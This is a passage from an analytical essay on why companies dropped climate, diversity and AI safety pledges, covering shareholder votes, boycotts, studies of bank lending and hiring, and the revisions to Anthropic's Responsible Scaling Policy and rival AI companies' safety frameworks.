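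Grumbach concluded that large corporations "appear to have folded under pressure for no financial gain". With hindsight, that may be right for many of them. According to The Emancipator, the researchers noted that the government had not used other major forms of regulatory retaliation against companies that kept their programs, though the paper came out before Accenture and Lockheed Martin settled their fraud cases. But boards had to decide in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the Justice Department would investigate such companies or the Federal Trade Commission would hold up their mergers. Dropping the programs may still have been a reasonable precaution, even if the feared retaliation didn't follow.

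### How shareholders voted

Votes show more directly what shareholders want, because an investor can back a climate proposal without selling anything. Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5% in the first half of 2024 to 10.6% a year later and 9.7% in 2026. These figures come from *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026), which summarizes a report by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on voting.

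Those averages include proposals from opponents of ESG, which won only about 1.6% in 2026. Without them, support rose slightly, from 14.3% in 2025 to 15.2% in 2026. The two sets of figures fit together if opponents' proposals made up about 40% of those that came to a vote:

(0.6 × 15.2%) + (0.4 × 1.6%) ≈ 9.8%

The small rise is weak evidence that investors had regained their enthusiasm. Activists filed 605 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2024 but only 275 in the first half of 2026, and the later ones tended to ask for less. Support rose from 12.1% to 18.2% for climate proposals, most of which asked companies to report their emissions or their efforts and targets for cutting them. One such proposal, at the homebuilder NVR, received 47.1%, the highest vote for any environmental or social proposal in 2026. The number of proposals in favor of DEI fell from 17 in 2025 to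 seven in 2026, and their average support fell from 15.8% to 12%.

The largest shareholders had withdrawn most of their support for environmental and social proposals before the election. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together own about 20% of the shares in the S&P 500, and they had backed a record number of these proposals in 2021. The Standard reported that Vanguard's support fell from 12% to 2% in one year, and in the 2024 season it backed none. That season, BlackRock supported 4% of the proposals, and State Street supported 6% of the environmental ones and 7% of the social ones, according to Financial Planning's *Big three money managers cut support for climate proposals*. If all three vote no and every share is voted, a proposal needs 62.5% of the remaining shares to pass.

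Other managers followed. The ten largest US managers made their biggest cuts in the voting year that ended in June 2024, and the next ten made theirs a year later, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sustainability* (2026). This timing is evidence for the lost-support explanation, which predicts that investors' votes weaken before companies retreat.

Their reasons for withdrawing are less clear. Vanguard said that there were more proposals and that better company disclosure had made many of them unnecessary. Mishra also thinks better disclosure may have contributed to the general decline, but adds that some investors probably feared a politically motivated backlash. Republican officials had been investigating the big managers since well before 2024, so the loss of support can't be fully separated from legal pressure. BlackRock recently described its role in a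 statement quoted by ESG Dive, saying that it "does not direct a company's strategy" and doesn't act collectively with other shareholders. Both claims would help its defense against the Texas lawsuit.

European managers also reduced their support, although Texas had less power over them. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found that eight European firms backed 60.3% of shareholder resolutions, including those on corporate governance, at large and medium-sized US companies in 2023 and 46.7% in 2025. The decline suggests that investors had reasons besides American politics, such as weaker proposals. The European firms were still about six times as likely to back a resolution as the three big index managers, which supported 7.5%.

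ISS's support for environmental and social proposals fell later and much more abruptly. It recommended voting for 43% of them in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*. In 2026 it opposed every proposal on board or workplace diversity. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order attacking the proxy advisers' influence, and Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) reports that J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo reduced their reliance on these advisers. To comply with a Texas law, As You Sow, an activist group that also gives voting advice, told subscribers that it would temporarily side with management on every vote at Texas companies.

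### What the defeat of anti-DEI proposals shows

Shareholders rejected proposals against diversity programs by even larger margins than proposals to extend them. At Costco in January 2025, more than 98% of shares voted against a request to evaluate the risks of its DEI practices, according to CBS News' *Costco shareholders reject an anti-DEI measure* (2025). Apple's shareholders rejected an anti-DEI proposal soon afterwards. Trump criticized Apple, and its share price dipped that day and then recovered.

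An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) counted anti-DEI proposals at 32 companies that year, all of which failed by margins of 97% to 100%. It called these votes the clearest proof that investors remained committed. In 2026 such proposals averaged 1.26% support, according to *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (Perry, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). Three activist shareholders submitted more than 60% of all anti-ESG proposals that year.

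The votes at Costco and Apple are poor evidence that shareholders are committed to DEI. Most shareholders vote with the board on most things, and both boards wanted to keep their programs. Shareholders also voted down proposals in favor of DEI by wide margins. What shareholders do after a board has retreated would be better evidence.

In 2026 several investors campaigned against Target's executive chair and lead director over the company's reversal on DEI and its muted response to immigration raids at its stores. Westcott reports that 12% to 13% of votes went against the two directors. That is high for a US company, where directors typically get about 98% support, but far from enough to remove them. Campaigners also opposed directors at four utilities that had retreated from their climate commitments, for example by delaying the closure of coal plants. Those directors still won 89% to 98%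 of the vote.

AT&T and Fastenal had stopped publishing data on the race and sex of their employees. Shareholder proposals to resume won 28.7% of the vote at AT&T and 23% at Fastenal, whose board didn't oppose the request. Both proposals lost, though these were good results by the standards of 2026.

Shareholders can be much tougher when their own rights are at stake. At Service Corp International, which had limited investors' ability to sue on the company's behalf, 57% of votes went against the chair of the governance committee. Southwest Airlines had done something similar, and 39% voted against its committee chair. Investors were therefore able to punish directors, but very few were willing to do so over a dropped climate or diversity pledge.

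### The boycotts of Target and Bud Light

Customers came closest to punishing a company for its retreat. Target cut back its diversity programs very publicly in early 2025, and a boycott followed, led mostly by Black churches and liberals. HR Dive reports that a 30-day protest during Black History Month grew into a year-long one. Costco had defended its programs just as publicly, and Grumbach told HRD that some spending shifted from Target to Costco. The Emancipator reports that the boycott hurt Target's sales and share price, and that its chief executive, Brian Cornell, stepped down amid the backlash.

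It is uncertain how much of Target's trouble came from the boycott. Target depends more than Costco on clothing and home goods, which shoppers give up early when money is tight. It also faced controversy over a Halloween costume and, later, criticism over the immigration raids. Some of these factors would have reduced store visits and sales even if nobody had objected to its DEI decision.

Comparing Target with other retailers gives an accurate estimate of the boycott's effect only if the boycott didn't change traffic at those retailers. Suppose 3% of Target's shoppers move to Costco, which had the same number of shoppers. Target's foot traffic falls by 3% and Costco's rises by 3%, so the gap between them is 6 points, twice Target's actual loss. Even an accurate estimate of lost visits wouldn't translate directly into lost sales, because the shoppers who stayed away may have spent more or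 less than average.

Folsz and Grumbach found that the shift in spending produced no lasting difference in stock performance between Target and Costco. This is consistent with The Emancipator's account of plummeting shares if the fall was temporary. The boycott evidently didn't end the dispute, since investors were still campaigning in 2026 over Target's reversal.

Conservative customers boycotted Bud Light in 2023 after the beer brand worked with a transgender person on a social media advertisement. Grumbach called it the only right-wing boycott that had affected a company's profits and market share. Beer, like the gasoline in Baron's account of the Shell campaign, is easy to boycott because another brand is usually available. Even if most boycotts fail, executives who remembered Bud Light had reason to worry about conservative customers when Starbuck's campaigns began in 2024.

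Customers can also put pressure on banks, though banks are less obvious targets. Mazet-Sonilhac, writing for Bocconi University, describes evidence that campaigns by nonprofit groups drove deposits away from less sustainable banks. A bank that retreats on climate could lose some of this cheap funding. If banks did lose deposits by leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the loss was too small, or too fully offset by other benefits, to show up in the studies of bank shares.

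### How strong the constituencies were

Shareholder support (S in the earlier model) was probably close to zero by 2024. For banks' climate pledges, it may never have been much higher, given the market's reaction to the alliance's founders. Support had looked much stronger in 2021 because a handful of organizations, mainly the three index managers and ISS, could swing votes at thousands of companies. This concentration also made support fragile, because politicians had to pressure only a few firms.

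Customers are harder to intimidate because an attorney general can't sue millions of shoppers. But they focused on one or two famous brands at a time, and Bud Light's customers punished the company for appearing too progressive. Customer support (C) was therefore positive for Costco and Target, probably negative for Tractor Supply, and close to zero for a company like Lockheed Martin, whose main customer is the federal government.

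## Whether the pledges had changed what companies did

How much the public lost when companies dropped their pledges depends on how much the pledges had changed the companies' behavior. Researchers have compared promises with conduct in all three fields. The best evidence comes from banking, because the European Central Bank (ECB) keeps records of nearly every business loan in the euro area.

### Lending by members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

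*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used those records to follow 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the NZBA. The alliance required members to choose which industries' emissions to target, and most chose power generation, oil and gas, and transport.

It isn't enough to check whether members lent less to those industries after joining, because oil companies may have wanted fewer loans from everybody. The study therefore makes three comparisons:

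1. It measures how members' lending to their targeted industries changed after they joined.
2. It subtracts the change in members' lending to other industries, which removes anything that affected all of a bank's lending.
3. It subtracts the same gap at banks outside the alliance, which removes anything that affected those industries whoever the lender was.

Suppose members' lending falls by 20% in targeted industries and 7% in others, while at other banks it falls by 18% and 5%. The effect of joining is then zero:

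(−20 − (−7)) − (−18 − (−5)) = −13 + 13 = 0

The members in this example lend a fifth less to polluting industries, but they would have done so anyway. The strictest comparison is between loans to the same company in the same year, such as a steelmaker that borrows from both a member and a bank outside the alliance. If the steelmaker needs less money, both loans should shrink.

By this test, joining made almost no difference. Members' lending to targeted industries rose by about 1% relative to other banks' lending, and the margin of error rules out a relative cut of more than 2.7%. Members were also slightly more likely than other banks to take on new clients in those industries. They didn't charge these companies noticeably higher interest rates. The results rule out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points, or €5,000 a year on a €10 million loan. Joining also didn't significantly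 increase members' financing of renewable power projects.

A bank could instead keep lending to polluters and press them to clean up. Sastry and colleagues found no sign of this either. Companies that borrowed mainly from alliance members were no more likely to adopt an independently validated emissions target, though this is a weak test because only about 200 of more than a million borrowers had such a target by 2023. The EU's carbon market allows a better test because it requires companies in certain industries to monitor their emissions. Among 844 of these companies, those whose main lender had joined the alliance didn't cut emissions any more than the others.

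Sastry and colleagues found that members' lending to targeted industries fell by about 20% after they joined the alliance, and by 13% relative to their other lending, but lending by banks outside the alliance followed a similar pattern. The abstracts of two versions of the study are therefore both right, though they seem to contradict each other. In the ECB version, they write that lenders "reduce credit in sectors they have targeted", and then compare members with other banks. In the version from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), they give only the comparison, writing that members don't reduce "credit supply" to those sectors. A member could therefore have truthfully reported a 20% cut as progress towards its target.

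These results have important limits. The data stop in 2023, seven years before the first targets fell due, and the ECB version cautions that the alliance was "at an early stage". Chief Investment Officer's *ECB Research Finds Climate-Aligned Banks All Talk, No Action* quotes that caveat, but its headline is much less cautious. The sample includes only euro-area banks, so it leaves out the six US banks that quit. The estimate for mining, which includes oil, gas and coal, is also imprecise. In the strictest comparison, it is consistent with anything from a 13% cut to a 12% increase. And if the alliance changed what every bank considered acceptable, comparing members with non-members would miss that effect.

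Even so, the study makes it unlikely that European members had given up much business for the alliance by 2023. That is evidence against the explanation that they later left because the pledge was costly, and for the explanation that it was empty. Investors who marked down the founding members' shares apparently expected them to give up business, but the loan records don't show that they did.

BlackRock made a similar admission when it left the asset managers' initiative, telling clients that its "participation in NZAMi didn't impact the way we managed client portfolios", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025). The Texas lawsuit gave BlackRock a legal reason to say so. But the center also cites a ShareAction analysis that found membership only weakly predicted how managers voted on climate proposals in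 2023.

### Bank pledges that did change lending

Other climate pledges by banks had larger effects. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) studied banks that signed up to the Science Based Targets initiative between 2015 and 2018. The initiative, run by several environmental and business organizations, checks companies' emissions targets against climate science. Using a sample of 2,216 companies around the world, they compared companies that already borrowed from these banks with those that didn't.

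The pledges led the committed banks to cut credit to high emitters they had ties with. A company whose direct emissions were one standard deviation higher had a fall in total debt of about 5.5%, and nearly all of that fall was in bank debt. The banks mainly stayed out of loans to high emitters rather than lending them smaller amounts. The affected companies shrank and invested less, but their emissions, which the pledges were meant to reduce, didn't fall. Their environmental ratings improved, mostly because they communicated and disclosed more.

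Kacperczyk and Peydró think the early pledges worked because banks made them before such pledges became standard, when signing was more likely to reflect real intent. This is plausible, but a bank that had already decided to lend less to polluters would also be among the first to sign, and its lending would fall whether or not the pledge had any influence. The two groups of companies followed similar trends before the pledges, which rules out a shift already under way but not a decision made at the same time as the pledge.

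*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024) examined 59 large banks that together made nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) from 2015 to 2022. On average, these banks shifted away from high-emission industries, but those that had joined any of three voluntary climate initiatives showed no robust difference from the rest. The study measures emissions by industry, so it wouldn't show a bank switching from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one.

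The largest effects come from a narrower promise to stop financing coal. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2023) found that banks' coal policies varied greatly in strength. Companies that depended on banks with such policies had trouble raising money elsewhere and were more likely to close coal power plants. The published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, estimates that the policies prevented 620 million tons of emissions.

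| Study | Pledge | Effect on lending | Effect on borrowers' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Net-Zero Banking Alliance, from 2021 | None found | None found |
| Hale and colleagues | Three voluntary climate initiatives, 2015 to 2022 | No robust effect | Not studied |
| Kacperczyk and Peydró | Early science-based targets, 2015 to 2018 | Less credit for high emitters | None found |
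| Green and Vallee | Policies to stop financing coal | Less financing for coal | 620 million tons less |

A coal policy specifies a type of loan the bank will refuse, whereas an NZBA target for 2030 left the bank free to make almost any loan in 2022. That difference probably explains much of the pattern, although coal was also declining in many countries, so abandoning it cost banks relatively little.

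### Diversity statements and hiring

In *Diversity Washing*, Baker and colleagues found significant discrepancies between what US companies said about diversity and whom they hired, according to Chicago Booth Review's *After DEI Controversies, Companies Made Limited Changes* (2025).

Three of the same researchers then looked at companies that controversy had given a particularly strong reason to improve. In *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, Larcker, McClure and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,300 controversies at listed US companies from 2008 to 2022, mostly over discrimination and unequal treatment at work. They tracked hiring with data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online profiles and résumés and estimates each person's sex and ethnicity from names and locations.

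After a controversy, the share of new hires who were women or non-white rose by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 59%. Most of the increase was in junior jobs and in departments outside the main business, such as human resources. Their share of departures rose almost as much, by 0.75 points. A company that hires and loses 1,000 people a year would therefore hire about eight more women or non-white people and lose seven or eight more, so the makeup of its workforce would hardly change.

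After a controversy, companies published more about diversity and became more likely to announce a diversity target, but neither the disclosures nor the targets predicted any change in hiring. Companies responded more strongly when the controversy attracted a lot of media attention or hurt the share price, but not when it was more serious. This suggests that outside pressure influences companies mostly in ways that outsiders can easily see.

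Share prices fell by 0.7% on average in the days around a controversy, or $70 million for a company worth $10 billion. This doesn't show that investors wanted diversity pledges, because the controversies included costly lawsuits, such as a pay case that Google settled for $118 million, which would lower a company's share price anyway. Larcker and colleagues also found that companies that made real improvements in diversity avoided the longer share price decline that the others suffered. They read this as a reward for credible action, but companies that are recovering for other reasons may also find it easier to recruit, and so to improve their diversity.

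The study mostly covers the years before the 2020 pledges, and it tests targets that companies announced under pressure after a scandal. Targets that companies set on their own initiative or tied to managers' bonuses might have worked better, although those tied to bonuses were also the most likely to attract a federal fraud case.

### AI companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

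Different versions of the paper give the average as 52%, 53% or 54%, and the scores that Wang and colleagues list for individual companies average 52.5%. For protecting model weights, the abstract gives 17% and the main text 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two out of three, so the average can't be higher than 21% and the 17% figure must be the right one.

Companies scored best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government consortium. But only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and half the companies scored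 zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of December 2024, so the scores may differ a good deal from what companies were doing then or have done since. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. The scoring was generous in one respect, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

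The study also can't show whether the pledge made any difference, because it has no comparison group of AI companies that didn't sign and no scores from before the signing. The search for evidence went back to January 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so some companies may have got credit for things they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly reflect what companies were doing before they signed.

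The evidence is therefore much weaker for AI than for banks. Sastry and colleagues could find that a pledge had no detectable effect because they compared members with similar banks that hadn't made one. If they had looked only at members, as Wang and colleagues had to, they would have seen a 20% cut in lending to targeted industries and might have called the alliance a success. An AI company could have a high score without having changed anything, or a low score despite large changes made in private.

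### Pledges that describe and pledges that bind

Some pledges only describe what a company would do anyway. Others are binding, here meaning that keeping them will at some point require the company to give up something it wants, whether or not a court would enforce them. A company that wants to sell a model already has reason to report the model's abilities, so a pledge to report them is descriptive. A pledge not to finance a profitable coal plant is binding because the company gives up the profit.

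JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon similarly wrote in a 2024 letter to shareholders, which Sastry and colleagues quote, that the bank would use the word "commitment" much more reservedly in future and would distinguish aspirations from binding commitments.

Companies seldom make binding pledges. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) notes that none of the banks it assessed had promised to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. When companies do make binding pledges, they often have to give something up only years later or under certain conditions. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a company intends to keep its word.

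Suppose two AI developers have both promised to hold back any model they can't make safe. One would keep the promise even if it cost $5 billion, and the other would give it up if it cost more than $100 million (the figures are invented). While their models are too weak to be dangerous, the promise costs nothing and both have perfect records. Then each builds a model it can't make safe, and holding it back would cost $1 billion. The first holds its model back and the second releases it. Their earlier records would not have helped anyone predict this. Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment was a promise of this kind.

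Companies can also change a pledge before it becomes hard to keep. The Harvard database showed that most US companies with emissions targets revised them before the target year, which makes outright failures rarer than they would otherwise be. A pledge that only described what a company already planned to do can also start to constrain it, even if the wording stays the same. That may have happened to JPMorgan's abandoned promise on its own emissions, as rising power demand made it more expensive to keep. Companies that still have net-zero targets should therefore get only limited credit for retaining them, since many of those targets aren't due until 2050.

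The loss from a dropped pledge is easy to underestimate, because studies of past conduct can show that a pledge hadn't yet changed anything, as with the NZBA by 2023, but not what it would have done in 2029, with the deadline a year away and a bank still well short of its target. The public lost little if the pledge only described what the company would have done anyway. But if it would eventually have forced a costly choice, the public lost a future restraint that wouldn't appear in any lending or hiring record.

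Outsiders may not notice when an AI safety pledge is put to the test. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in safety frameworks also makes a company's decisions hard to predict. The company usually sets the danger threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. If it concludes that a profitable new model falls just short of the threshold, it can release the model and say it kept its promise.

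## How AI companies rewrote their safety pledges in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, having never had to act on it. The company publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so anyone can check what it promised, when each promise changed and which ones remain.

### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. It expected the next level's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous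 models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government policy, presents the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

Originally, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened this exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research group GovAI. After that, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. So Anthropic's promise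 had depended on its rivals' conduct for 16 months before the rewrite.

The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
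2. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. It would not train any model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place.

Anthropic expected the second step to be rare, and it met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 without needing it. The problem was the next level, ASL-4, whose safeguards Anthropic expected to need once a model could substantially help a state weapons program or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but the security part meant stopping government hackers from stealing the model's weights.

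Anthropic had also trimmed the policy before 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that most of the danger came from elsewhere, such as users who get around a model's safeguards. That may well be true, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

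### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved several of its old promises into the recommendations.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
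| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models that could help people with basic training build weapons | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from government hackers | Required once a model dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A case that the company has the risks of misaligned models under control | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended for the whole industry |
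| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model comes out | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Future safety work | ASL-4, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic gave up its obligation to add stronger safeguards later, but didn't lower any it already had. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

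The main addition is Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. It may argue partly from marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. In an invented example, terrorists need only one unguarded model to make a pathogen, and the yearly chance of an attack is 2% once such a model exists. If a rival has already released one, the marginal risk of releasing a second is close to zero. Every later developer can truthfully make the same argument, but the yearly chance of an attack is still 2%.

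If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the company's safety work, must approve the report. Anthropic must also admit when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms. These are real procedural hurdles, but none would stop a release that the board and the trust favored. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has removed a lot of important information from the public version.

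The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap include keeping central records of all important AI development work and finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards better than outside bug bounty hunters do. Anthropic will grade its own progress. It has promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 covers three situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant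 effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

The word "all" matters because, if Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, one careless rival is enough to release it from any obligation to delay. If it had four close competitors and only three were careful, it couldn't show that all of them were, so it wouldn't have to delay. A close race with a careless rival is also when keeping a commitment to pause would hurt Anthropic most, and the company has said it expects something like this to happen.

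The AI developer in the earlier model would likewise promise again only if its rivals did, and Anthropic has effectively written that condition into its policy. The condition will be hard to meet even if rivals behave well, because they would have to prove it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether they do.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The changes went in both directions.

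In April Anthropic added that it was free to pause even when the appendix didn't require it, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) fairly described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented a pause, but the addition doesn't commit the company to pausing. Later that month Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose friendly ones.

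In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrowed access to the full Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance would have seen them without redactions; now at least 200 employees will. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. But employees are among the few people who can tell whether the public version omits something important, so letting fewer of them read the full reports weakens that check.

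Anthropic also keeps changing its threshold for automated AI research, which determines when the appendix applies and when a report may need outside review. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July Anthropic added that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if AI tools were merely keeping progress steady. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools but continues at its usual rate with them, AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the second test isn't met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which steady progress isn't. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

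By April Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals. It had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't show whether anything has become more secure.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, credits Anthropic for announcing the change to its policy before it had to. But he says that people had relied on the old commitments, and that breaking them makes future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. Some had taken jobs at Anthropic, or dropped their objections to it, partly because of what they understood it to have promised.

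Critics have good evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged this understanding. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. Hubinger has since maintained that the old comments were about what the policy's conditions were, not whether they would ever change.

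Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't follow. But he concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The policy's wording supports the critics for 2023 and Karnofsky for the period after October 2024. The first version had no general exception for cases where rivals were careless, and in a footnote on other companies' models, Anthropic rejected the kind of argument it now accepts. Later versions had such an exception, but in the May 2025 version it was in footnote 17, and Anthropic still opened the policy by describing it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.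 Someone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic had promised much more than it had.

Few of these critics think Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, but wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. Those views are consistent, because if a company faces no consequences for dropping a pledge when it has a good reason, outsiders can rely on its next pledge only as far as they trust its judgment.

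Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three choices once it believed it couldn't meet its future requirements alone. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it thought would hand the lead to less careful companies. It could keep the commitment and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the third, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

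They still object that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies release will get less attention. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that by its own logic it should be lobbying harder for regulation. Finally, they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

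### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception in October 2024. OpenAI's is a little stricter because the rival must have released a system, whereas under Anthropic's the rival only had to be about to cross a threshold.

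Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its first framework, published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if its risk was critical and couldn't be reduced. But Meta counted only dangers that its model would uniquely make possible, so the model would not cross the threshold if a rival's model or some other tool already gave attackers the same help.

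That February, Google also dropped a more specific promise, a list of uses its AI principles had ruled out since 2018, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. The promise was unusually easy to check, and it excluded business that Google might want. Google seems to have dropped it more to make itself available for government work than to escape a penalty.

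### The Future of Life Institute's index

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute noted that some now made their pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers argued that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Its two-page summary added that these companies were backing away from their commitments while publicly calling for a pause.

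The finding covers quite different changes. Anthropic deleted a general commitment, while OpenAI added an exception to its requirements. Both changes reasonably count as weakening, but a company with an exception still has to justify using it.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the overall index on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores, out of 4.

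| Company | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth place, up from sixth |
| xAI | F, and down from fourth place to seventh |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, ranked between Meta and xAI. No company scored above C− on preparing for threats to human survival.

Anthropic ranked first even though it had dropped its best-known commitment that February. The reviewers valued its transparency, research and governance, but the institute still urged it to reverse the change. A company's overall grade is therefore a poor measure of whether it keeps its pledges. The grades also depend partly on cooperation. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and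 three of the four failed. Those three may have worse practices, or they may only have given the reviewers less evidence to credit.

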